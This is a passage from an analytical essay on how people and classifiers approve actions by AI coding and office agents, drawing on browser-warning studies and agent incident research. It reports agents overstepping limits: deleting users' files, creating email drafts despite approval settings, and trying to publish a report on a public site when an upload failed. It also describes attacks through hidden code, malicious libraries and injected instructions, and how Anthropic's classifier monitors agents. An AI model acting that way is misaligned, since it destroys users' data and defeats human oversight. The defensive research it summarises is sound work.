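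The two figures cover different decisions, because the final survey included apps that people had installed before the study. The gap may also partly reflect the usual difference between what people say about privacy and what they do. But Bonné and colleagues suggest another cause: people had not understood some permissions until a question spelled them out. A person might take "storage" to mean that an app can save its files, then learn that it can also look at her photographs. In O'Neill's terms, she consented under the first description and not the second. Shen, Wei and colleagues, in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, likewise criticise phone systems for giving very limited information with each request, which makes it hard to understand what a permission allows and what the risks are.

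Expectations are less useful to someone approving an agent's actions. A person who opens a voice recorder expects it to need microphone access, but if she asks an agent to combine two spreadsheets, she probably doesn't know whether it should install extra software first.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

A browser checks a secure website's certificate when it connects, much as Office checks the certificate of a macro's publisher. If the check fails, someone may be intercepting the connection, or the owner may have set up the site badly. The browser usually can't distinguish the two, so it stops and shows a warning that the user can bypass. Browsers also warn about sites that spread malware and about phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away passwords. These warnings rely on a list kept by Google that is almost always right.

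Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore browser security warnings. In one study, however, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) therefore measured how people responded to warnings during ordinary browsing. They collected data on 25.4 million Chrome and Firefox warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, from people whose browsers shared usage statistics. For each kind of warning, they calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed.

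| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing rates are close to unsafe approval rates because very few of those warnings are false alarms. All four are below 25 percent, so most people will heed a warning that is rarely wrong. The certificate rates are harder to interpret because an unknown share of those warnings come from misconfigured sites rather than real attacks.

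Part of the gap between the two certificate rates comes from how the browsers work. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site with a faulty certificate but proceeds to a second such site nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome, although she behaved identically in both. Chrome also blocked people from some important sites when the certificate failed, so its figures exclude any cautious decisions they might have made there.

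People decided quickly whether to bypass Chrome's certificate warning. Of those who bypassed it, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47 percent of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. They bypassed the most common certificate error both fastest and most often, which the researchers regard as a sign of fatigue. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of certificate warnings, and no one in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". If the warnings had followed O'Neill's proposal of a short disclosure with an easy way to get more information, almost all of these users would have seen only the short disclosure.

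Technical skill did not reliably make people cautious. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, bypassed 31 percent of Chrome's phishing warnings, compared with 18 percent for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it is a reason to doubt that programmers are automatically safer approvers.

### Safer clicks without better understanding

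Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. In a first experiment, it briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, and adherence, the share of users who didn't proceed past the warning, rose from about 30 percent to 44 percent. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then designed a new warning, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They preferred comprehension, meaning that people understood the warning and made an informed decision. If that failed, they wanted adherence, to keep people safe.

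They defined comprehension of the warning as knowing that the threat came from someone on the network between the user's computer and the site, that the user's data on that particular site was at risk, and that a false alarm was less likely at a well-run site such as a bank.

The old warning had the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a paragraph about certificates, operating systems and security credentials. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The old text scored at an eleventh-grade level on a readability formula, and the new text scored between sixth and seventh grade.

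The researchers tested this text and the text of four existing browser warnings, using 7,537 survey responses from internet users in the United States. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the error while checking email, and offered two answers: the computer might get malware, or a hacker might read the email. The second was correct, and random guessing would pick it half the time. With Chrome's old text, 37.7 percent chose it, and with the new text, 49.2 percent did.

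The new text did not help people identify which data was at risk. When the warning concerned a bank's website, with either version 18 percent correctly picked bank statements. More than 60 percent chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. People did better on false alarms, rating an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, but this was true of every browser's wording.

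The researchers also used real warnings in pre-release versions of Chrome to test adherence, or how often people heeded the warnings. Adherence was 30.9 percent with the old text and old design, 32.1 percent with the new text in the old design, and 58.3 percent with the new text in a new design. The new design had a bright blue button for leaving the site, while the link for continuing was plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design because it uses visual cues to promote one choice. After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later.

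The new wording slightly improved one aspect of comprehension and barely changed behaviour, whereas the new design changed behaviour a great deal. The survey used a neutral layout, so its results can't show whether the design also taught people something. But a blue button contains no information about networks or data, and the researchers did not claim that it informed anyone; they wrote that they had failed at their main goal.

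A design can therefore protect people without informing them. That seems defensible here, because leaving a website is usually a minor inconvenience and an intercepted connection can do serious harm. But it is not informed consent, because the person who presses the blue button is following the browser makers' judgment, much like a patient who tells the doctor to decide. The size of the safety gain is also uncertain, because the researchers could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. Some of the additional people who turned back were only avoiding a site with an expired certificate.

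Mozilla set similar goals when it redesigned Firefox's warnings. *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes adherence as making "the informed, pro-safety choice", and says this means staying away from a potentially unsafe site, especially if the user does not fully understand the situation. By that definition, a user could make an "informed" choice without understanding the situation. It is clearer to separate understanding from adherence, as Google's researchers did, and measure each.

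### How experts and novices read the same warning

Interviews by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues help explain why simpler text achieved so little. The researchers showed five warnings to ten people with training or experience in computer security and to twenty novices, including students, office workers and professional musicians. None of the novices worked in computer security or had taken a college course in it, but the researchers did not exclude people who could program. For each warning, participants had to explain the message, predict what each button would do and recommend one, as if a friend who was not good with computers had asked for help.

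The experts tended to ask what the friend had just done to trigger the warning, and they judged whether an action was safe before taking it. Novices more often judged the message by its appearance and found out whether an action was safe by trying it. Eight novices cited a warning's appearance as a reason to trust it. The experts thought a strange appearance was a reason for suspicion, but they didn't think a normal appearance proved that a warning could be trusted.

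The two groups disagreed about an email attachment that the friend could either open or save. Experts preferred saving it, because antivirus software could then scan the file before it ran. Seven novices thought saving was more dangerous because it would put the file on the computer permanently, while opening it would only show a preview. They knew what "open" and "save" meant in everyday English and reasoned sensibly, but they started from a false belief about what opening a file does.

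Certificates confused the novices even more, and 16 of the 20 made incorrect statements about them. Many thought a certificate had something to do with viruses, although neither the warning nor the scenario mentioned viruses. Six thought banking sites must be safe because banks have good security, and some therefore advised the friend to continue. The experts saw that the site might not belong to the bank.

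The researchers chose a sample of this size to learn what people believe, not how common each belief is. Respondents to the larger Chrome survey generally thought an attack more likely on a banking site, so the novices' trust in banks may be less widespread than the interviews suggest. The confusion with malware appears to be common, since about half of the survey respondents chose the malware answer even with Google's improved text.

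Simpler wording cannot correct a false belief that the prompt does not mention. An approver who thinks running a script is like previewing a document will probably allow it "to see what happens", even if she understands every word of the prompt.

### What repetition does to attention

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues observed habituation to warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Researchers had often inferred habituation from careless clicks. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. This suggests that inattention is partly biological and that telling people to be more careful will not help much.

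The same team designed a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. People's responses to it declined much less, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse movements. In a follow-up study, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found that people habituated over a five-day working week and that the changing warnings kept their advantage throughout.

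*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) then tested the idea outside the laboratory. For three weeks, participants saw privacy permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices. Adherence to the standard warnings fell substantially. Among people who saw the varied warnings, it fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

Varying a warning's appearance keeps people looking at it but doesn't help them understand it. Chrome's lasting success also has limited relevance to prompts that appear often, because most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, whereas an agent may ask for several approvals during one task.

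### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Opinionated design works for browser warnings because browser makers know which answer is safer. Akhawe and Felt could set a goal of a zero click-through rate for all three kinds of warning and make the browser responsible for avoiding false alarms. The same goal for permission prompts would make the agent useless, because users would refuse every request.

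In the Chrome field experiment, people bypassed about 69 percent of warnings with the old version and 42 percent with the new one. Suppose a redesigned permission prompt reduced approvals by the same amount for harmful and wanted requests alike. In the earlier invented batch of 10 harmful and 90 wanted requests, users would block about three more harmful requests but also about 25 more wanted ones, and they would soon want to turn the prompts off.

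An agent's maker could still use the technique for the few commands that users almost never want, such as one that erases an entire disk. For most commands, the safer answer depends on the task and the files' contents, so a bright blue Deny button would generally be bad advice when the request is legitimate.

Browser makers also have a much easier writing task. They need text for only a handful of situations, and they can test each sentence on thousands of people before release. Even Android had only 134 permissions to describe. An agent writes new commands for each task, so nobody can test in advance whether people will understand the description of a particular command. Google's researchers had the easier task, many survey responses and years of published advice on wording warnings, yet about half of their respondents still mistook the danger for malware.

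## The raw command prompt in coding agents

Most coding agents avoid the difficulty of describing a new command by showing the command itself. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) reproduce a permission prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with everything that changed when the command ran. A user had asked Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`. Codex wrote a four-statement script and asked whether to run it.

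### One word in one file

In order, the parts of the script do the following:

- `set -e` makes the script stop as soon as one of its commands fails.
- `if [ ! -f ../foo ]; then` checks whether `foo` is missing. The exclamation mark means "not", and the two dots mean the folder one level up.
- `echo "ERROR: ../foo does not exist" >&2; exit 1; fi` runs only if the file is missing. It prints an error message and ends the script.
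- `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` opens the file, changes every "hello" to "replaced", and saves the result over the original.
- `rg -n "replaced|hello" ../foo` searches the file for either word and prints the lines it finds, which lets the agent check its work.
- `|| true` makes the script count as successful even if that search finds nothing.

Only the `sed` command changes anything. The file had contained two lines, "hello" and "world", and afterwards it contained "replaced" and "world".

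The user's seven-word request, in nearly plain English, describes this effect better than the script does. But she can't rely on it to answer the prompt, because the prompt is there to catch scripts that do something other than what she asked. For example, the `sed` command replaces the letters "hello" even inside a longer word, so if the file had contained "Othello", it would have become "Otreplaced".

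The script also obscures the most unusual thing about the request, which is that the file `foo` was outside the project folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex can normally edit files in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere. The file's location is therefore probably why the prompt appeared, but the two dots are the only sign of it in the prompt.

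### What "don't ask again" allows

One of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". This permits much more than replacing words, though that is all it seems to cover. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves such an answer in the user's settings as a rule that matches the start of a command. In later sessions, any command that starts the same way runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that otherwise confines Codex to the project folder.

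A rule for `sed -i` doesn't include "hello", "replaced" or `foo`, which come later in the command, so it would also allow `sed -i d` followed by the name of any file the user can edit. That command deletes every line in the file. The version of `sed` on most Linux computers can also start other programs, so a rule that seems to be about editing text could allow almost anything. Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe attackers using the options of an approved command in this way.

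The rule may also be narrower than it looks. Codex can split a simple chain of commands and check each one against the rules, but it treats a script that contains `if` or symbols such as `>&2` as a single command that starts with `bash`, the program that runs it. If the version of Codex in the example worked as documented, a rule for `sed -i` would not match the script the user was looking at. She could see nearly the same prompt the next day, even though she had already allowed Codex to run simpler `sed` commands on all her files.

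Codex may also suggest which opening words to save as a rule. OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully, but someone who could not read the script can't do that either. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses such rules for its own engineers to allow common harmless commands and to block dangerous ones or require approval for them. The published example covers two commands that display proposed code changes, and it was written by someone who knew what those commands did.

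### Why reading the command is not enough

Reading a command may not reveal all of its effects, for three reasons. The approver may not know the language it is written in. The code that matters may be in a file that the prompt doesn't show. Or the effect may depend on the state of the machine or on other people's software. Learning to program solves only the first of these problems.

In the Codex script, a single vertical bar inside the quotation marks means "or", while two bars outside them mean "if that fails". A careful reader who hasn't learned this can't work it out from the prompt.

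People who can't read code may still know that it is risky. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing what they want to an AI tool. A third were non-coders with no formal training or professional experience in programming, a third were novices, and a third were professionals. The three groups gave similar answers about the quality of AI-generated code and tended to agree, for example, that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed.

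The groups differed more in how they responded to problems. Non-coders were the most likely to agree that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. They were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of looking for the cause themselves. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never do were non-coders.

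These differences were fairly small and self-reported. All three groups generally agreed that they test or review code carefully, which is hard to reconcile with non-coders' answers about debugging. Fawzy and colleagues therefore present the gap between noticing risks and dealing with them as a hypothesis to be tested by watching people work. They also found that people who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often, and that group membership no longer predicted the answers once the analysis included such habits.

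The survey did not test permission prompts, but it suggests that a general warning would add little to them, because non-coders already believe that AI-generated code can be faulty. They need a way to check the specific command they are being asked to approve.

Zhong and colleagues give `python3 setup.py` as an example of a short but opaque command. It runs the code in a file called `setup.py`, and knowing the language doesn't help much because the command doesn't show that code. The prompt looks routine, but a person who approves it authorizes whatever the file contains. A programmer could read the file first, though it might run several others.

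To see how agents handle hidden code, the researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command did unexpected damage. In one, a program that tidies code layout also deleted documentation. Some projects kept the destructive instructions in a single readable script, while others put them behind a chain of files or in a program supplied without its source code. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects, and Gemini failed in nine. In every project, Codex's sandbox stopped the command, and Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers didn't count this as a success because the prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects.

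A program answered the permission prompts in this test, so the test can't show what people would have decided. But it shows that being able to read code offers little protection to someone who doesn't read it. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash, which read code fluently and could have read most of the hidden instructions. In one project Copilot did read the scripts, noticed the problem and asked the user before continuing. Newer models may read the scripts more often.

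The same command can also do different things on different days. Programmers use `cargo build` to turn code in the Rust language into a working program, usually along with libraries written by strangers. Zhong and colleagues imagine that one of these libraries is malicious. During the build, it reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that can give access to other computers, and alters the settings that load whenever she opens a command line. The prompt shows only `cargo build`, as it would for a harmless build.

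This scenario is invented, but the researchers cite recent attacks that used compromised libraries against coding agents. To rule out such an attack before pressing Allow, a programmer would have to inspect every library in the project and every library those libraries use, which hardly anyone does.

A command's effects can also vary without an attacker. In the Codex example, `../foo` refers to a different file depending on the folder the script starts in, and the prompt as reproduced doesn't show that folder. Some harms become visible only across several commands that each look harmless.

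### How programmers answer these prompts

Many programmers don't read permission prompts carefully either, which suggests that the language may not be the main obstacle. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. Many look at only one part of the request, such as the file name or the command.

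A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Even attentive programmers were not always sure what they had approved. 73 percent of respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, but 62.6 percent had doubts about whether agents' actions matched the descriptions they were shown. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different.

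The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. The answers are also self-reported.

Two thirds of the programmers said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3 percent said they were more likely to approve one with clear limits on what the agent could reach. Most were wary of deletion. A sales manager could make all of these judgments about her own files if she knew that the agent was going to delete something, and where. A programmer can often work that out from the command, but she cannot.

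### What 290 reports of misuse show

Zhong and colleagues also studied what happens when agents misuse their access to files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

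Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 involved a demonstrated attack, and 83 involved a flaw with no demonstrated effect. The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so its labels for the first 100 could be compared with the researchers' own. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went.

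User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without review, for instance by turning on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on files. These figures add up to 111, so six reports must involve both problems.

The report counts don't show that uninformative prompts do less damage than automatic approval. If a user turns off prompts because she can't understand them and later loses files, her case is counted only in the larger group, automatic approval. The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. That is plausible, but a count of reports can't establish why people changed their settings.

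The harm was permanent in 40 percent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could determine whether recovery was possible, with 23 percent losing all the data and 17 percent losing some. Recovery took substantial effort in another 29 percent and was easy in 31 percent. Some of the easy recoveries relied on Git, a tool that programmers use to keep earlier versions of their files. Few office workers use Git, so the same mistake could do them more harm.

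These figures can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many commands users approved without trouble over the same two years. People who pressed Deny in time are also missing, since they had no damage to report. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one. Non-programmers are less likely to post on GitHub, so the collection probably misses many of their losses. The reports do show that agents destroy files in ordinary use and that approval prompts sometimes fail to prevent it.

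Some destructive commands never trigger a prompt, because the software that triggers prompts often relies on the command text too. Claude Code comes with about 150 rules that match patterns in commands, and Codex with 120. A rule that catches `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, will miss a line of Python that deletes the same files. Filters that didn't account for a command's real effect contributed to 52 of the reports. Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a file system that holds changes back until the user has reviewed them.

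### How common the design is

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. They found that 15 of them ask users to approve actions while the agent is working. The products differ in what they show at that moment, as these examples from their analysis illustrate:

| What the approver sees | Examples |
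|---|---|
| A bare request to allow the action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The raw command | Claude Code |
| An explanation of the risk as well as the command | Gemini CLI, when it requests wider access |
| A comparison of a file before and after the change | Claude Code, for file edits |
| A plan of the work | Devin |
| A summary, with details on request | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

The most informative displays tend to accompany less common kinds of approval, such as approval of a whole plan. Wang and colleagues write that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. They think technical users can judge an action from this but non-technical users typically can't. They didn't test this on users, and examples such as `python3 setup.py` suggest that the command isn't always enough for technical users either.

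Wang and colleagues regard the popularity of human approval as evidence that it works better than the automated alternatives, although they admit its current form is unsatisfactory. But human approval may also be popular because a prompt that displays a command is easy to build and leaves the decision, and perhaps the blame, with the user.

Approval prompts are also frequent. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. On average, Claude Code needed 0.9 decisions from the user per task, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. Codex needed only 0.4, because its sandbox lets it work freely inside the project. The program that answered the prompts chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a person who approved each action separately might see more prompts.

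Documentation doesn't always match what a product does, so Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. They gave each agent access to a resource where possible, such as a test Gmail account or a folder, set it tasks under each available setting, and then tried to revoke the access. All except ChatGPT's agent mode relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The usual alternative was to let an AI model approve actions, often with little visibility or control for the user.

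Some settings were misleading. Claude sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when the researchers had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.

Claude Cowork, the office agent, is the most relevant of the five. Its permission request said that it would delete files in a folder, which is an improvement on shell syntax. But the request covered the whole folder, so a user who agreed had not approved the deletion of any particular file. The permission also lasted longer than the prompt suggested, because Cowork could still delete files in the folder if the user later reopened the task. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission within the app, although under O'Neill's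 account of consent, withdrawal should be easy.

### Changes since the surveys

Some prompts can now explain the command. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (August 2026) describes a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+E, that works on supported prompts and explains a command and its risk, without running it, before the user decides. However, the user has to ask for the explanation, and very few people who saw Chrome's certificate warning clicked "Help me understand".

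The handbook also recommends asking five questions before approving anything, including which files or accounts the command touches, whether it is reversible, and whether it could reveal a password or other credential. The answers are close to the material risks that a doctor would have to disclose, but here the approver has to work them out, and a non-programmer can't do that from the raw command.

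Other designers have concentrated on when to ask. *PegasusAI Studio* (November 2026) describes a tool for scientists in which the agent, by default, can edit the user's project and data folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in her home folder. One reason is that the agent's own permission settings are there, and a careless edit could loosen them. A scientist can understand a boundary between folders without reading code, but it doesn't protect the data inside the project, which may be what she cares about most.

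OpenAI's Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, although she can have a second AI model review them instead. In folders under version control with a tool such as Git, Codex recommends a setting that lets it edit files and run commands there without asking. In other folders, it recommends read-only access, under which every edit and command needs approval. This is sensible because mistakes are harder to undo without version control. But most non-programmers keep their documents in ordinary folders, so if they accept the recommendation, they will have to approve commands that a programmer would never be asked to approve.

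## The test of 1,053 paid reviewers and the move to automated review

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that a second AI model, instead of the user, decides whether most actions may run. Users now see far fewer permission prompts. The company defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes the largest published experiment on how people answer these prompts. By late October Anthropic was extending this default to most of its apps, including those used for office work.

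### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

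The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated review, called auto mode, relies on a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Given the same commands, it blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

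| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The unsafe approval rate was 86 percent for the testers and 11 percent for the classifier. A split of 800 to 6 is too uneven to be due to chance.

Having a tester check whatever the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers stopped 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

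Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Research on habituation would predict this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and some of the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been fast and careless from the start.

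### What the result supports

A tester who approved the command might not have read it, might have read it without recognising the danger, or might have recognised the danger and not cared, since the files belonged to a research company and she was being paid to finish. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same difficulty, and many of their participants said afterwards that they had felt safe. Someone with her own tax records in the folder may look more carefully. Anthropic didn't ask the testers what they thought the command would do, so the experiment measured their decisions but not their comprehension.

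Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers approved harmless commands either. If they approved all of them, the gap between their approval rates for harmless and harmful commands was 13.6 percentage points, which is the largest it could have been. After 50 prompts, the gap was at most about 5 points. An approver who never reads the prompts would have a gap of zero, so these testers did not do much better than that.

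The experiment also lacks a false alarm rate for the classifier. Without one, its 89 percent score is not enough to judge it, because software that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic had published a false alarm rate in March, but it came from different data.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the test, and it has a commercial interest in users working without interruption. The same article says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are batches of proposed code changes. A clearly dangerous command that nobody asked for is probably an easy test for a classifier instructed to block whatever the user didn't authorize. Agents' real mistakes tend to look more like part of the task. These problems couldn't plausibly explain the whole 75-point gap, but they could make the classifier look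 better than it is in daily use.

The testers were not lay users, though Anthropic doesn't describe their programming skills. People who can't read commands seem unlikely to recognise more of the dangerous ones than the testers did. They might still refuse more of them out of general wariness, but they would then probably refuse more legitimate requests too. The experiment can't show whether this would happen because nobody in it was approving office work.

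### Why 97 percent proves little

Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully people review requests, though they were the usual evidence of carelessness before this experiment. Anthropic put the rate for Claude Code users at 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe and wanted, an approver who studies each one and never makes a mistake will also approve 97 percent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The planted command is better evidence than any number of logged approvals because it tests whether people notice a request they ought to refuse.

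Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. So users don't accept everything Claude proposes. A plan is written mostly in ordinary language, and the user sees it before the work starts, when she still remembers what she wanted and can compare the plan with it.

But people also have more to object to in a plan. A user may reject a plan only because she wants the steps in a different order, whereas she has little reason to reject a routine command that follows from a plan she accepted. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that users read plans carefully and commands carelessly, but it does suggest that they will push back when asked about what they want. Answering that question is also the only part of the approver's job that a non-programmer can do.

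People's settings are more informative than their clicks. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. Without automated review, many users would realistically have had no review at all.

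### Developers who know the risks

Two late-2026 surveys of developers help explain these habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, nearly two thirds of them in the United States. Of seven kinds of action, 64 percent of respondents said they approved at least one without close review often or very often. The share was highest for using the internet and connected tools, at 36 percent, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent.

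Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the tasks differ because in code review developers examine something that already exists and can wait, while to approve an action they must predict, in the middle of other work, the effects of something that hasn't happened.

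Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't aware of any. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could physically harm someone were also less careful than the rest about six of the seven kinds of action. These are correlations in self-reported data, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable, but the results give little support to the idea that warning people would make them answer prompts better.

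Developers who inspected diffs, which compare a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

They also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into overlapping groups. Two thirds wanted the agent to be more reliable. About a third wanted to see what it was doing and why, about a third wanted limits on what it could reach, and 19 percent wanted to be able to undo its mistakes. In all, 59 percent wanted at least one of these last three. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily create "a large, silent failure".

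Salerno and colleagues found similar conditions in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. They also found a good deal of skimming. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2 percent were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. More than half would never give the agent administrator rights, and 61.7 percent would never give it sensitive data.

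Almost none of these conditions require reading code. A bookkeeper can understand that an agent may read the invoices but not change them, or that she can restore yesterday's version. Before they stop checking each action, developers mostly want a limit on the damage an agent can do, and a non-programmer can want that for the same reasons.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Their interviewees clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or had a deadline, so software that used such clicks to infer what users want would mostly be measuring how rushed they were.

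### How automated review works

Anthropic's classifier follows written instructions instead of predicting what the user would click. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering article from March, describes the process:

1. Claude Code first lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user has allowed in advance. It ignores rules broad enough to permit any code at all.
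2. It also lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the action again and reasons about it before answering. This removes most of the false alarms.
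5. If the second answer is also to block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its real effect, even if the agent has wrapped the command in a harmless-looking script, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the upload and asked the user what to do next.

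The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate program screens the files and web pages before their contents reach the agent. Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system and strengthened it where they found weaknesses.

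Removing this material deprives the classifier of useful information. In the case of the downloads folder, the classifier would receive the woman's request to delete old installers and a command that deletes every old file, and it might block the command because the two do not match. But it would not know that one of the files was her lease, because the list of files came from the output of an earlier command, which the classifier would not receive.

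The exemption for edits inside the project also suits programmers better than office workers, few of whom use version control.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond the task the user had set. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

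A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach. At these rates, the classifier would correctly block about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. A wrong block does little harm, since Claude usually tries another method, but a user who sees a block shouldn't assume the action was dangerous.

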